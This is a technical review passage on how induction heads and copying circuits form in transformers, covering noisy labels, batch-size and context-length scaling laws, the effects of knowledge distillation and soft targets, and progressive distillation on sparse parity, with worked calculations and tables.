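Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, added noise to the trigger-token task. Each trigger is followed by its usual output for that sequence with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise by a noise token that is the same in every sequence. The noise token resembles the English word "the", which often comes after "to" even when the context also suggests a name. In the main experiment, half of the labels after a trigger were noise ($\varepsilon = 0.5$).

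The two-layer model learned the noise first, giving the noise token a high probability after every trigger within very few steps. The copying circuit formed later and more slowly, much as it does without noise. Once it had formed, the induction head attended only to places where the correct output, not the noise token, followed the trigger. A model trained without noise attended to every position after a trigger, but learned to skip the noise tokens when the researchers continued its training on noisy sequences.

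The finished model gave the noise token a probability of about 50%, which is right for this data. When the researchers removed the MLP layer after the induction head, the rest of the model gave the correct output a probability of about 98%. The copying circuit had become nearly perfect, and the uncertainty in the model's predictions came from somewhere else.

A calculation for a simplified model explains this division of labor. After one training step at learning rate $\eta$, the MLP layer gives the noise token a lead of about $\eta\varepsilon$ over all other tokens, while the attention layer gives it a lead of only about $\eta\varepsilon/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size (65 here). The leads differ because the MLP layer receives the trigger directly, whereas the untrained attention layer receives an average of the whole sequence. Once the MLP layer predicts the noise, attending to correct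 outputs helps more than attending to noise tokens. When the researchers left out the MLP layers, the attention layer had to store both, but it kept the noise in a small, separate part of its value matrix.

Something similar seems to happen in real language models. Chen and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, an open model with many saved checkpoints, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model predicted "the" from about step 10 of training and began to prefer the correct name only after about step 2,000. At step 14,000 the name was 2.3 times as probable as "the". Removing the weaker components from some MLP matrices raised this ratio to 12.3. The task needs more heads than the basic copying circuit, so it is only a rough parallel.

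The noisy task offers some reassurance about soft targets, because labels that gave the copied token only 50% on average still produced a circuit that copies almost perfectly. It also shows why output probabilities are a poor measure of copying. A student that gives "Gym" 90% could have a weak induction head, or a strong one whose output another layer weakens, so the attention pattern is needed to tell which.

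The noisy task is only partly comparable to learning from a teacher, however. Its noise was always the same token after the same trigger, which is about the easiest pattern for an MLP layer to store. A teacher's errors depend on the context, so no single association could capture them. The noisy task is also harder in one respect, because the noise appears in the text the model reads as well as in the labels. A soft target changes only the label, so the earlier "Gym" is still in the text for the model to copy.

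### How batch size and context length affect the timing

Language models learn from many kinds of tokens at once, so it isn't obvious that their copying circuits should form at a predictable time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they do. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text and varied two settings. The batch size $B$ is the number of sequences per update of the weights, and the context size $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. They dated formation to the point where the best head's prefix-matching score first bends upward. The number of updates to that point follows

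$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}} .$$

Each update processes $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of training tokens is

$$U B C = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38} .$$

The following values come from these equations:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates until formation | Tokens until formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | about 2,800 | about 46 million |
| 32 | 1,024 | about 2,200 | about 71 million |
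| 512 | 1,024 | about 780 | about 410 million |

With larger batches, the circuit thus forms after fewer updates but more tokens. A paper that measures training in updates and one that measures it in tokens could easily disagree about which of two runs formed the circuit earlier.

Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues trained the models up to 350 million parameters themselves and used saved Pythia checkpoints for the larger ones. When they repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds, the circuits formed at similar points in training.

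The law probably doesn't transfer exactly to every model. OLMo processes about 4 million tokens per update, so the law predicts formation after roughly a billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues assumed that formation would be over by OLMo's first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. Xu puts the onset for OLMo 1B much later, at about 23 billion tokens, perhaps partly because the thresholds differ. The law also has no term for the learning rate or the kind of target.

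It does help in judging the size of any delay from soft targets. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. The toy model of three growing numbers gave a delay of about 11% for a target of 0.9, a smaller change than either. A fair comparison of training with and without a teacher therefore has to use the same batch size and context size for both.

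The effect of context size seems to contradict the quadratic law from the item–label task, where longer contexts delay the circuit's formation. Discussing a similar conflict with another study, Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context puts more tokens into each update, contains more repeated pairs to learn from, and makes the right position harder to find. The item–label task has one prediction per sequence and a fixed pattern of repetition, so only the added difficulty remains. In ordinary text, the other two effects seem to outweigh this difficulty, at least when training is measured in updates. When it is measured in tokens, a longer context delays formation in text too, but only in proportion to $C^{0.38}$.

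The final loss gives little reason to think that forming the circuit earlier is always better. With a context of 1,024 tokens, larger batches moved formation to an earlier update, until the gain leveled off above a batch size of about 128. Final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes. All these runs used the same number of tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates, which probably explains the higher loss. We can therefore infer little about the finished model from when the circuit forms, unless everything else is equal.

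### How much repetition a circuit needs

No induction heads formed in runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where prefix-matching scores stayed flat throughout training on a billion tokens. Such short texts rarely repeat a pair of tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues suspected that the circuit needs a minimum of repetition. They first tested this by choosing pieces of web text with more or fewer repeated pairs, keeping batch and context sizes constant. No induction heads formed in the run where only 30% of the pieces contained a repeated pair. Above that level, more repetition made the scores climb more steeply. It had no significant effect on when the climb began, but the correlation was −0.64, and there were too few runs to rule out that repetition leads to earlier formation.

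For a more precise test, the researchers generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real text and controlled two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, so that the sequence reads "A B … A" and the model has a chance to copy. *Reliability* is the probability that B then follows again, making copying correct.

They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations, with contexts of 64 tokens. A clear boundary separated the combinations that produced induction heads from those that did not. The curve they fitted to it is

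$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378} .$$

On this curve, the fitted prefix-matching score of the best head is 0.5. Some examples show the trade-off:

| Frequency | Reliability needed | Share of all tokens that complete a repeated pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 48% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 37% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 16% | 15% |

How reliably copying gives the right answer matters more than how frequently tokens complete a repeated pair. The circuit can form when fewer than 1% of tokens complete a repeated pair if copying is nearly always right, but it needs about 15% if copying is right only a sixth of the time. At 10% reliability, the circuit did not form at any frequency. The boundary is somewhat blurred, since induction heads appeared at 10% frequency and 30% reliability, slightly below the curve that marks it.

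Repetition alone was not always enough to produce an induction head. In other experiments, the researchers generated text from artificial tables with chosen properties. When the next token did not otherwise depend on the current one, the prefix-matching score stayed low even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. These models did some copying by other measures, so the result depends partly on how an induction head is defined. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, a clear induction head formed only when the text also resembled natural language in two other ways: a few tokens were very common and most were rare, and the tokens fell into groups with similar successors.

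The boundary also suggests where soft targets would be most likely to do harm, if a teacher's label affects the student roughly as a lower reliability would. These experiments did not test that assumption, because they changed the text and not the labels. If copying is always right and the teacher gives the copied token 90%, the student stays well above the boundary, unless repeated tokens are as rare as 1%. But if copying is right only 40% of the time and repeated tokens have a frequency of 10%, the text is barely above the boundary even without a teacher. A teacher that gave the copied token 20% instead of 40% would then push the student well below it. By this reasoning, a small loss of certainty is harmless for most copying, and a teacher is most likely to do harm if it copies badly in text where copying is already unreliable.

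Some models below the boundary might have formed induction heads with more training. They trained on a billion tokens, which may not be enough to distinguish a long delay from a permanent failure.

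## Training on a teacher's soft targets in the trigger-token task

Goyal and colleagues added a small trained transformer to the trigger-token task as a teacher. They compared students that learned from hard targets alone with students that also learned from the teacher's soft targets. The experimenter knows the true probability of every next token in this task, so they can score copying and ordinary prediction separately.

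### The experiment and its results

The vocabulary has 64 tokens, and each sequence is 64 tokens long. As in the original task, a fixed table gives the probability $\pi_{ij}$ that token $j$ follows token $i$. Goyal and colleagues designed this table themselves instead of estimating it from Shakespeare. Its low-entropy rows concentrate the probability on three to five tokens, its high-entropy rows are nearly uniform, and its medium-entropy rows lie in between. In each experiment, 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen tokens act as triggers. If $t$ is a trigger and $c$ is its output in a particular sequence, the table for that sequence becomes

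$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \begin{cases} \pi_{ij} & \text{if } i \neq t \\ 1 & \text{if } i = t \text{ and } j = c \\ 0 & \text{if } i = t \text{ and } j \neq c \end{cases}$$

The teacher was wider than the students and had twice as much data:

| | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Width (length of each position's vector) | 128 | 64 |
| Training sequences | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Soft targets | none | none, or $\alpha = 0.5$ with $T = 2$ |

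All the models had two to four layers. The researchers trained them with Adam and a learning rate that declined along a cosine curve, and tested them on 4,000 other sequences. For the ordinary rows of the table, they measured the KL divergence between the true row and the student's predictions, and for the triggers, the student's accuracy at producing the copied token.

The distilled students learned the high-entropy rows from fewer samples than the students without a teacher. The two groups did about equally well on the low-entropy rows. The distilled students did worse on the triggers, which Goyal and colleagues call a consistent drop. They plot these results but do not state the size of the differences in the text. They attribute the drop to the teacher's imperfect predictions, which add noise to a label that was already correct.

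The drop is surprising in one respect, because the teacher had seen more data than the students. In the billion-parameter comparison, a teacher that had seen more data than its students gave them an advantage on copying tasks, and the deficit appeared only when the teacher and students had seen the same data.

Models have fewer chances to copy in the sandbox than one would expect from the number of triggers. If all 64 tokens are about equally common, each trigger occurs only about once per sequence. Roughly 64% of trigger occurrences are then the first of that trigger in the sequence, where a model can only guess the output. Copying is possible at fewer than two positions in an average sequence with 5 triggers, and at about seven with 20. Bietti and colleagues left first occurrences out of their accuracy, but Goyal and colleagues do not say whether they did. If Goyal and colleagues included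 them, even a model that copied perfectly would score only about 37%. Including them would also lower the scores of both kinds of student and make any difference between them look smaller.

The students also had little data, only 8,000 sequences. Bietti and colleagues used 512 new sequences for every update, so they would have used up that many in about 16 updates. The sandbox students almost certainly trained on the same sequences many times, as did the teacher with its 16,000. A teacher trained on so little data may well copy imperfectly on new sequences. Goyal and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher's copying accuracy, but they do not report it.

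### Why a teacher helps with high-entropy rows

Goyal and colleagues' Proposition 1 accounts for the advantage on high-entropy rows. They prove it for a simpler case in which each sequence has only two tokens, the student is a table of probabilities, and no row of the true table has more than $p$ nonzero entries.

With a perfect teacher and $\alpha = 1$, each token needs to appear in first position only once, because the soft target contains the whole row. Finding how many sequences the student needs is therefore the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to get all $k$ different coupons. The number grows in proportion to $k \log k$. For 64 tokens, it averages about 304, and 458 sequences are enough with a probability of at least 95%.

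Without a teacher, the student has to estimate each row by counting. If token $i$ has occurred $n$ times in first position, the estimate of $\pi_{ij}$ has a variance of $\pi_{ij}(1-\pi_{ij})/n$. Adding up the expected errors over the row's nonzero entries gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\pi_i - \pi_i\|_1 \;\le\; \sum_{j} \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{ij}(1-\pi_{ij})}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} .$$

To keep a row's expected error below $\epsilon$, $n = p/\epsilon^2$ occurrences are enough. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 400 occurrences for a row with four possible successors and 6,400 for a row with 64. The student would need at least 25,600 sequences if all 64 rows had four possible successors, and at least 409,600 if they all had 64, compared with about 304 with a teacher.

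Goyal and colleagues say that a student without a teacher needs about $p/\epsilon^2$ times as many samples, which would be 400 and 6,400 times as many here. The figures above give ratios closer to 84 and 1,350. The rule of thumb is too high because someone who wants one of each coupon wastes many boxes on duplicates while looking for the last few, whereas someone who wants hundreds of each wastes few. A teacher still saves more samples when a token has more successors.

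The sandbox results for ordinary tokens fit this account. The students' 8,000 sequences contain about 500,000 transitions, or nearly 7,900 per token. By the same bound, simple counting would leave an error of at most 0.09 in a uniform row and 0.02 in a row with four successors, so a teacher had little noise to remove in the low-entropy rows.

However, Proposition 1 does not explain how copying circuits form, because its two-token sequences have no earlier trigger to copy from and its model is a table of probabilities with no attention heads. The proof also shows only that the distilled student ends up identical to its teacher, so it guarantees a good student only if the teacher is perfect.

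Triggers do not fit the division into low- and high-entropy rows. The output after a trigger changes from sequence to sequence, so for a model that ignores the context it is uniformly distributed, as in the high-entropy rows, where a teacher helps most. The output is certain only for a model that can already find the trigger's earlier occurrence. A student without a copying circuit therefore has to learn that these outputs are predictable, and the question is whether soft targets make this harder.

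### How much weaker the push toward the copied token is

At the start of training, a student assigns each of the 64 tokens a probability of about 1/64. The push on the copied token's logit is its target probability minus 1/64, which is 0.984 for a hard target. A soft target weakens this push by an amount that depends on the teacher's confidence and the temperature.

Suppose the teacher's logit for the copied token is higher by $L$ than those of the other 63 tokens, which are all equal. At temperature $T$, the soft target gives the copied token

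$$s = \frac{1}{1 + 63\,e^{-L/T}} .$$

With a lead of $L = 8$, the teacher gives the copied token a probability of 0.979 at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$, the setting in the sandbox, the lead shrinks to 4 and the probability falls to 0.464. The student's target averages this with the hard target, giving $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.464 = 0.732$. The starting push is then 0.716, about 27% weaker than with a hard target alone.

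The same calculation for other leads, always with $\alpha = 0.5$, shows how much depends on the temperature:

| Teacher's lead $L$ | Copied token at $T=1$ | Copied token at $T=2$ | Push weaker by, at $T=1$ | Push weaker by, at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 10% | 27% | 45% |
| 6 | 86% | 24% | 7% | 39% |
| 8 | 98% | 46% | 1% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 70% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 12 | 99.96% | 86% | 0.02% | 7% |

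At $T = 2$, even a very good teacher weakens the push by 27%, while at $T = 1$ only a poor one weakens it that much. The drop in copying accuracy may therefore come more from the temperature than from the teacher's mistakes. Goyal and colleagues attribute it to an imperfect teacher, but the sandbox experiment doesn't separate the two causes. In their billion-parameter runs, they tried temperatures of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 and chose 1, which gave the best results on standard benchmarks. The sandbox experiment is meant to explain these large models, but it adds flattening that they were trained without. Repeating it at $T = 1$ would show how much of the drop remains.

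The low-entropy rows provide a partial check on this argument, because flattening should distort them too. Suppose a row divides its probability equally among four tokens, and the teacher's logits for those tokens are 8 higher than for the other 60. The teacher then gives the four tokens a total probability of 99.5% at $T = 1$, but 78% at $T = 2$. A student that matched the mixed target perfectly would give them 89%. Its KL divergence from the true row would be about 0.11 nats, and more training would not reduce it.

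Goyal and colleagues found no such disadvantage on low-entropy rows. Perhaps the teacher's leads there were much larger than 8, or neither kind of student got close enough to the true rows for the distortion to matter. Large leads on these rows would not rule out a strong effect on the triggers. Low-entropy rows are the same in every sequence and easy to learn, so a teacher could predict them with high confidence while its copying circuit was still weak.

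A push that is 27% weaker need not make learning 27% slower, either. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so if every gradient shrank by the same proportion, the updates would stay about the same size. In the sandbox, the gradients shrink by different proportions at different positions, so whatever else the same weights are learning could still hinder the copying circuit. The soft targets also make the gradients at other positions less noisy, which could help the circuit. The size of the push suggests that a harmful effect is plausible, but doesn't show how large it would be in a trained model.

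### Dividing the student's logits as well

The calculation so far uses Goyal and colleagues' loss, which applies the temperature only to the teacher. The classical version also divides the student's logits by $T$ in the soft part of the loss and multiplies that part by $T^2$. The hard part stays at a temperature of 1, as the textbook chapter *Knowledge distillation* describes.

Let $p$ be the student's ordinary probability for the copied token and $p^{(T)}$ its probability after dividing the logits by $T$. The total push on the token's logit is then

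$$(1-\alpha)(1 - p) + \alpha\, T\, \bigl(s - p^{(T)}\bigr) ,$$

where the factor $T$ is what remains of $T^2$ after the derivative has contributed $1/T$. For the teacher with a lead of 8, the choice of version matters a great deal:

| Where the temperature applies ($T = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$) | Starting push compared with a hard target | Student's final probability for the copied token |
|---|---|---|
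| Teacher only | 27% weaker | 73% |
| Teacher and student, with the factor $T^2$ | 4% weaker | 98% |
| Teacher and student, without the factor | 39% weaker | 98% |

The final probabilities differ because only the first version trains the student to reproduce the flattened distribution. In the other two, the hard target makes the student slightly more confident than the teacher.

If the sandbox code used the classical version with the factor of $T^2$, the temperature would explain very little of the drop, and the teacher would have to be considerably worse at copying for the argument to work. Goyal and colleagues refer to their own equation for the sandbox loss, so the version with the temperature on the teacher alone is more likely. They say they will release the code, which would show which version they used.

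### A soft target as a less reliable hard label

A soft target can be compared directly with noisy text. Suppose that instead of training on the mixed target, which gives the copied token 73.2%, the researchers drew a single token from this distribution each time and used it as a hard label. The label would be the copied token 73.2% of the time and each of the other 63 tokens about 0.43% of the time. Let $b$ be the mixed target and $Y$ the label drawn from it. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the expected loss is the same:

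$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim b}\,[\ell(Y, p)] = \sum_j b_j\,(-\log p_j) = \ell(b, p) .$$

Training on this soft target therefore also gives the student the same expected gradient as training on hard labels that obey the copying rule only 73.2% of the time. Bietti and colleagues derive a similar property for the weight matrices in their simplified model, where the average gradient depends on the labels only through the difference between the target and predicted probabilities.

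The two kinds of training differ in how much the gradient varies around this average. With randomly drawn labels, the gradient on the copied token's logit has a standard deviation of 0.44 at each position, which falls to 0.044 when averaged over 100 positions. The soft target gives the average gradient every time. It should therefore work at least as well as labels that are right 73.2% of the time, provided the noise affects only the labels and not the text the model reads.

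This does not make the soft target better than the original hard target. When a trigger occurs for the second time, the hard target is always right, so there is no noise to remove. The soft target helps at a trigger's first occurrence, where the hard target is just one of 64 equally likely outputs and teaches the student nothing useful about that sequence. A good teacher spreads its probability evenly over those outputs, and an equal mix of the teacher's distribution and the hard target has a quarter of the hard target's variance. About two thirds of trigger occurrences in the sandbox are first occurrences, so this benefit could offset part of the harm at the later ones.

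Goyal and colleagues ran a related comparison on their large models. Students trained on a single token sampled from the teacher at each position did better than students without a teacher, and students trained on fuller soft targets did better still. This suggests that the teacher's information and the lower noise of soft targets both help, but the comparison did not measure copying separately.

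Suppose the teacher spreads its errors evenly over all the wrong tokens. The mixed target, which gives the correct token a probability of 73.2%, then equals 72.8% of the hard target plus 27.2% of a uniform distribution. The student's initial prediction is also uniform, so the uniform part produces no gradient at the first update. The gradient for every weight in the model is therefore 0.728 times the hard-target gradient, which makes it smaller but leaves its direction unchanged.

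This matters because the direction gets the circuit started. Bietti and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the trigger-token task, one gradient step on each of three matrices, starting with the output matrix, is enough to build the copying circuit. If the errors were evenly spread, the first step would be shorter, and a higher learning rate could make up for it.

Experiments with noisy text support the same conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' task, the copying circuit formed even though half of the labels after a trigger were wrong, and they report similar observations at other noise levels. If unreliable labels act like unreliable text, labels that are right 73% of the time would also lie above Aoyama and colleagues' reliability boundary when more than about 2% of tokens repeat an earlier one.

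### Errors that favor particular tokens

A teacher that is unsure of the copied token may not spread the remaining probability evenly. It may give more to a token that usually follows the current one in the training data, even though a different token is correct in this context. The total probability on wrong tokens could be the same whether the spread is even or uneven, but the two affect the student differently.

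When the errors are evenly spread, the copied token stays the most probable at any mixing weight. A higher temperature shrinks its lead but never changes the tokens' ranking. A student that matches its targets therefore still copies correctly whenever it outputs its most probable token. In the example with a target of 73.2%, the copied token is about 170 times as probable as any other.

Now suppose the teacher gives the copied token 40% and a common successor 55%. If $s_c$ and $s_g$ are the probabilities that the soft target gives to the copied token and to the common successor, the copied token has the higher mixed target as long as

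$$1 - \alpha > \alpha\,(s_g - s_c) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the copied token gets 70% and the common successor 27.5%. With $\alpha = 0.9$, they get 46% and 49.5%, so a student that matches its targets perfectly gives the wrong answer. The common successor overtakes the copied token at about $\alpha = 0.87$. When $\alpha$ is 1, as in Gemma 2, the student has no hard target to correct the teacher's errors.

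At $\alpha = 0.5$, the copied token always has the highest target in the sandbox, however bad the teacher is, as long as the trigger has occurred before. The hard target alone gives the copied token 50%, and no wrong token can get more than 50% from the teacher. The teacher's errors can still make the student less confident or slow its learning.

Errors that favor one token can still cause more trouble during training. Chen and colleagues' model gave the noise token a probability close to 1 within about five steps, long before the copying circuit formed. A common successor would have the same advantage because it is the same token in every sequence, so small updates toward it add up. The copied token varies between sequences, so updates toward it largely cancel out unless the model uses the context. A half-formed copying circuit then has to outweigh a strong competing prediction. Even in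 a student that matches its targets, the copied token in the example is only about 2.5 times as probable as its rival, so a slight weakness in the circuit could make the rival more probable.

Bietti and colleagues found another drawback of predictable outputs. In one variant of their task, they drew each trigger's output from the ordinary table during training, so common successors were also the most likely outputs. The trained models copied less accurately when the test outputs were unusual. Models trained with uniformly drawn outputs copied both common and unusual outputs well. This experiment changed the text as well as the labels, but it suggests that a student may learn a narrower form of copying if its targets repeatedly give high probability to tokens it could have predicted from the table.

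It is less clear which errors the sandbox teacher made. The triggers seem to have stayed the same throughout an experiment, while their outputs varied between sequences. If the outputs were uniformly distributed, no successor was more common than the others, and a teacher that failed to find the earlier output would have spread its probability fairly evenly.

With several triggers in a sequence, though, the teacher could also confuse their outputs. Suppose four different triggers have occurred, and the teacher has learned to attend to tokens that follow triggers but not to tell the triggers apart. It would give each of the four outputs a probability of 25%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the student's targets would be 62.5% for the right output and 12.5% for each of the others. These targets reward the student for learning the same partial solution, and that kind of reward seemed to delay full copying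 in Edelman and colleagues' experiments.

Students need not repeat such errors when hard targets remain in the mixture. Lu and Liu report students that outperformed their teachers on most benchmarks. However, benchmark scores do not show which of the teacher's errors a student learned to correct, and it may not have corrected those in copying.

### Whether the teacher slows copying or prevents it

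Goyal and colleagues describe the effect in several ways. In the heading of the relevant section, they ask why the learning of induction heads slows down, and in a caption they write that an imperfect teacher "may even slow or hinder" it. In the abstract of the conference version, they say more broadly that distillation impairs in-context learning. A slower student would eventually catch up with enough training, but a student whose circuit never forms would not.

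The calculations suggest that distillation is more likely to delay copying than to prevent it permanently. In the sandbox, copying is the best answer for both kinds of student, so a distilled student that fitted its targets perfectly would copy as accurately as one trained without a teacher. If it copies less accurately, it either needed more training or data to fit its targets, or got stuck in a solution that is not the best fit to them. Too little training or data is the simpler explanation, since evenly spread errors leave the direction of the first update unchanged.

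The toy model of three growing numbers gives a rough estimate of the delay. In it, the wait before the sudden improvement is inversely proportional to the early push, so a push that is 27% weaker lengthens the wait by about 37%. Even a teacher that gave every token a probability of 1/64, whatever the correct output, would only halve the push at $\alpha = 0.5$ and so double the wait. At $\alpha = 1$, the same teacher would provide no push, and the student could not learn copying from the teacher's targets.

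A modest delay can still look like a failure when training stops at a fixed point, because copying accuracy rises so abruptly. If the student without a teacher makes this jump 60% of the way through training, a 37% longer wait puts the distilled student's jump at 82%, and both finish with high accuracy. If the student without a teacher jumps at 80%, the distilled student would jump at 110%, after training has ended. Only the student without a teacher would then finish with high accuracy, although the distilled student needed only a little more time.

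The declining learning rate makes this more likely, because updates near the end of training are very small under a cosine schedule that falls to zero. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, training ends before the distilled student's jump whenever the other student's jump comes later than about 42% of the way through. To find out whether the distilled student catches up, the researchers would have to stretch the whole schedule or keep the learning rate constant. Adding steps at the end would not help, because the learning rate is already close to zero there.

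The limited data could have a similar effect. A student that goes over 8,000 sequences many times can memorize some of the outputs instead of learning to look them up. Memorizing lowers the training loss, which weakens the training signal for forming a copying circuit, and a delay in forming the circuit leaves more time for memorizing. Training on new sequences at every step, as in the original task, would remove this problem. If the gap between the students then closed with longer training, the teacher would only have delayed copying. If the gap persisted, the case for a lasting obstacle would be much stronger.

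In the sandbox, Goyal and colleagues measure "induction head accuracy" by whether the model produces the right token after a trigger. They report no attention patterns or prefix-matching scores, so their results do not show what happened inside the students. Low accuracy could mean that the induction head had not formed, that the previous-token head was weak, or that an MLP layer overrode the output of a working circuit.

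The definition of accuracy also affects the interpretation. Accuracy normally counts how often the most probable token is right, so a student that gives the copied token a probability of 73% scores as well as one that gives it 100%. If the researchers instead sampled each answer from the student's probabilities, the first student would score only 73%, even with a perfect copying circuit. Prefix-matching scores would avoid this ambiguity.

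## Cases in which a changed training target speeds up learning

Teacher errors that favor a common successor can hinder copying in the trigger-token task, but errors can also help a student if they contain information that correct labels lack. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a task in which a small student learned from a partially trained teacher what it could not learn from a fully trained one.

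### Finding six relevant inputs among 100

In this task, called sparse parity, each example is a list of 100 numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. The label is the product of the numbers at six positions, which stay the same throughout training. The model has to learn which six.

In this task, flipping any one of the six numbers flips the label, so knowing only five of them doesn't help predict it. No single input correlates with the label, and there are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six positions from 100. Accuracy stays near 50% for a long time and then jumps, much as it does when a copying circuit forms.

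The teacher was a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, and the student had the same design with only 100 units. Both trained on a new example at every step. The wide teacher learns faster because its many units search for the six positions in parallel, but its jump still came only after about 10 million steps. Panigrahi and colleagues saved a copy of the teacher every 100,000 steps and trained the student on each copy in turn. With this procedure, called progressive distillation, the student learned about as fast as the teacher had. It learned more slowly from the data alone or from the finished teacher alone.

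To see which copies mattered, the researchers then trained each student on just one of them for a million steps before switching to the finished teacher. They tried copies from the beginning, middle and end of the teacher's jump, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Only the student that started with the middle copy reached 100% accuracy.

Transformers behaved similarly. When the teacher had two layers and 32 attention heads and the student had four heads, a single copy of the teacher saved during its jump was enough to make the student learn considerably faster.

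### Why the half-trained teacher helps

During its jump, the teacher's answers correlate with each of the six relevant inputs much more strongly than with the other 94. The correct labels have no such correlation, so it must come from the teacher's mistakes. If $y$ is the correct label, $g$ the teacher's answer (both +1 or −1) and $x_j$ one of the inputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,x_j] = \mathbb{E}[y\,x_j] + \mathbb{E}[(g-y)\,x_j] = \mathbb{E}[(g-y)\,x_j] ,$$

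because $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j]$ is zero.

Suppose the correlation with each relevant input is 0.1. The teacher then outputs +1 in 55% of cases where that input is +1, and in 45% of cases where it is −1. The noise in an average over $n$ examples is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this difference is clear after about a thousand examples. The student can therefore find the six inputs one at a time instead of searching through combinations. It then only has to learn how to combine them, which it can do from the finished teacher's correct labels.

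Random mistakes would not have this effect. If a teacher gave the wrong answer on a random quarter of the examples, its labels would be a noisier version of the data and would not correlate with any single input.

A nearly perfect teacher makes too few mistakes to help the student. Each example has only one correct label, so the teacher's answers are almost the same as the labels in the data. If the correlation were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the student would need about ten million examples to detect it.

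Panigrahi and colleagues prove such a speedup for a task with $d$ inputs, of which $k$ matter, and for students about $2^k$ units wide. With correct labels, the number of examples needed to find the relevant inputs grows at least as fast as $d^{k-1}$. With answers from a half-trained teacher, it grows only as $k^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For $d = 100$ and $k = 6$, these expressions give 10 billion and 36, but the constants are unknown, so they do not predict how long a particular run will take. The proof also assumes large batches, while the experiments used one example per step.

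The theorem rules out a speedup from a finished teacher only when the teacher's loss is tiny. If the loss is $\epsilon$, the teacher's correlations with single inputs are at most about $\epsilon$, and using them takes at least about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples. For a loss of 0.01, that is 10,000 examples, which would still be far fewer than learning without the correlations takes, if the correlations were as large as this bound allows.

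The explanation is also not quite complete, and Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that another factor may contribute. With a higher learning rate, the teacher's answers no longer singled out the relevant inputs individually, but they did correlate with products of two or three of them, and the student still benefited. In one transformer run, the correlations rose a second time later in training, but a copy of the teacher saved at that point did not help the student.

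A finished teacher still contains the missing information, but not in its outputs. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, Gupta and Karmalkar (2025) first trained the student's hidden layer to match a random projection of the teacher's hidden layer, then trained the student on the teacher's outputs. This worked about as well as progressive distillation and needed no saved copies of the teacher from earlier in its training. A student trained only on the finished teacher's outputs was still failing after two million examples. In the distilled pretraining discussed here, students also receive only output probabilities from the teacher.

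### Informative errors and soft labels

Panigrahi and colleagues deliberately made these students' labels almost hard. They set the teacher's temperature to $10^{-4}$, so that a difference of only 0.001 between its two logits gave the higher one a probability of 99.995%. In effect, the student was trained only on the teacher's top answer, right or wrong. Results were similar at any temperature below 0.01, and also when they used the top answer as a hard label. The speed-up therefore came from the pattern of the teacher's mistakes and did not depend on soft targets.

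Softer labels sometimes hindered learning. At a temperature of 1, students could learn sparse parity more slowly. In a similar experiment with artificial grammars, the larger of two students could do worse with progressive distillation at temperature 1 than with distillation from the finished teacher alone. The researchers leave the effect of temperature to future work.

It is easy to confuse how widely a teacher's label spreads its probability with whether the label's errors point toward the solution. In sparse parity, a hard label can help the student even when it is wrong. Soft labels can also be unhelpful, for example when a high temperature flattens the predictions of a teacher that copies perfectly.

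Panigrahi and colleagues did not test copying, and it is unclear which teacher errors would help a student learn it. In sparse parity, the half-trained teacher relies on the same six inputs as the full solution. A teacher that predicts a common successor instead of the copied token relies on information the copying circuit does not use, so its errors seem unlikely to help. A teacher that finds the triggers' outputs but confuses which output belongs to which trigger is more promising. To imitate it, a student would have to learn which tokens come after triggers, and that could encourage a previous-token head to form, unless the student got stuck at this partial solution.

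The training schedule also matters. The parity students trained with the half-trained teacher for a million steps, then switched to one that was nearly always right. Goyal and colleagues used the same teacher throughout, so any copying errors it made stayed in the students' targets until the end of training.

### Artificial grammars and real text

The same approach worked on tasks closer to language. Panigrahi and colleagues generated strings from artificial grammars with only three tokens, hid 30% of the tokens in the strings and trained small BERT models to fill them in. BERT is a kind of transformer that uses the text on both sides of a gap. Both the teacher and the student had four layers, but the teacher had 32 attention heads and the student had eight.

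The teacher's loss barely moved for the first 5% of training, fell quickly over about the next 20%, and then declined slowly. The most useful single copy of the teacher came from the middle of the rapid fall, at step 1,000 of 8,000, when its predictions depended most on the immediately neighboring tokens. Nearby tokens seem to play the same role as single inputs in sparse parity, giving the student something to learn first and build on. Students that learned from a series of copies ended up relying less on the nearest tokens and making better use of longer contexts.

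The researchers also trained 12-layer BERT models on Wikipedia and books. A student with four attention heads per layer predicted masked tokens more accurately when it learned from successive checkpoints of a 12-head teacher than when it learned from the final checkpoint alone.

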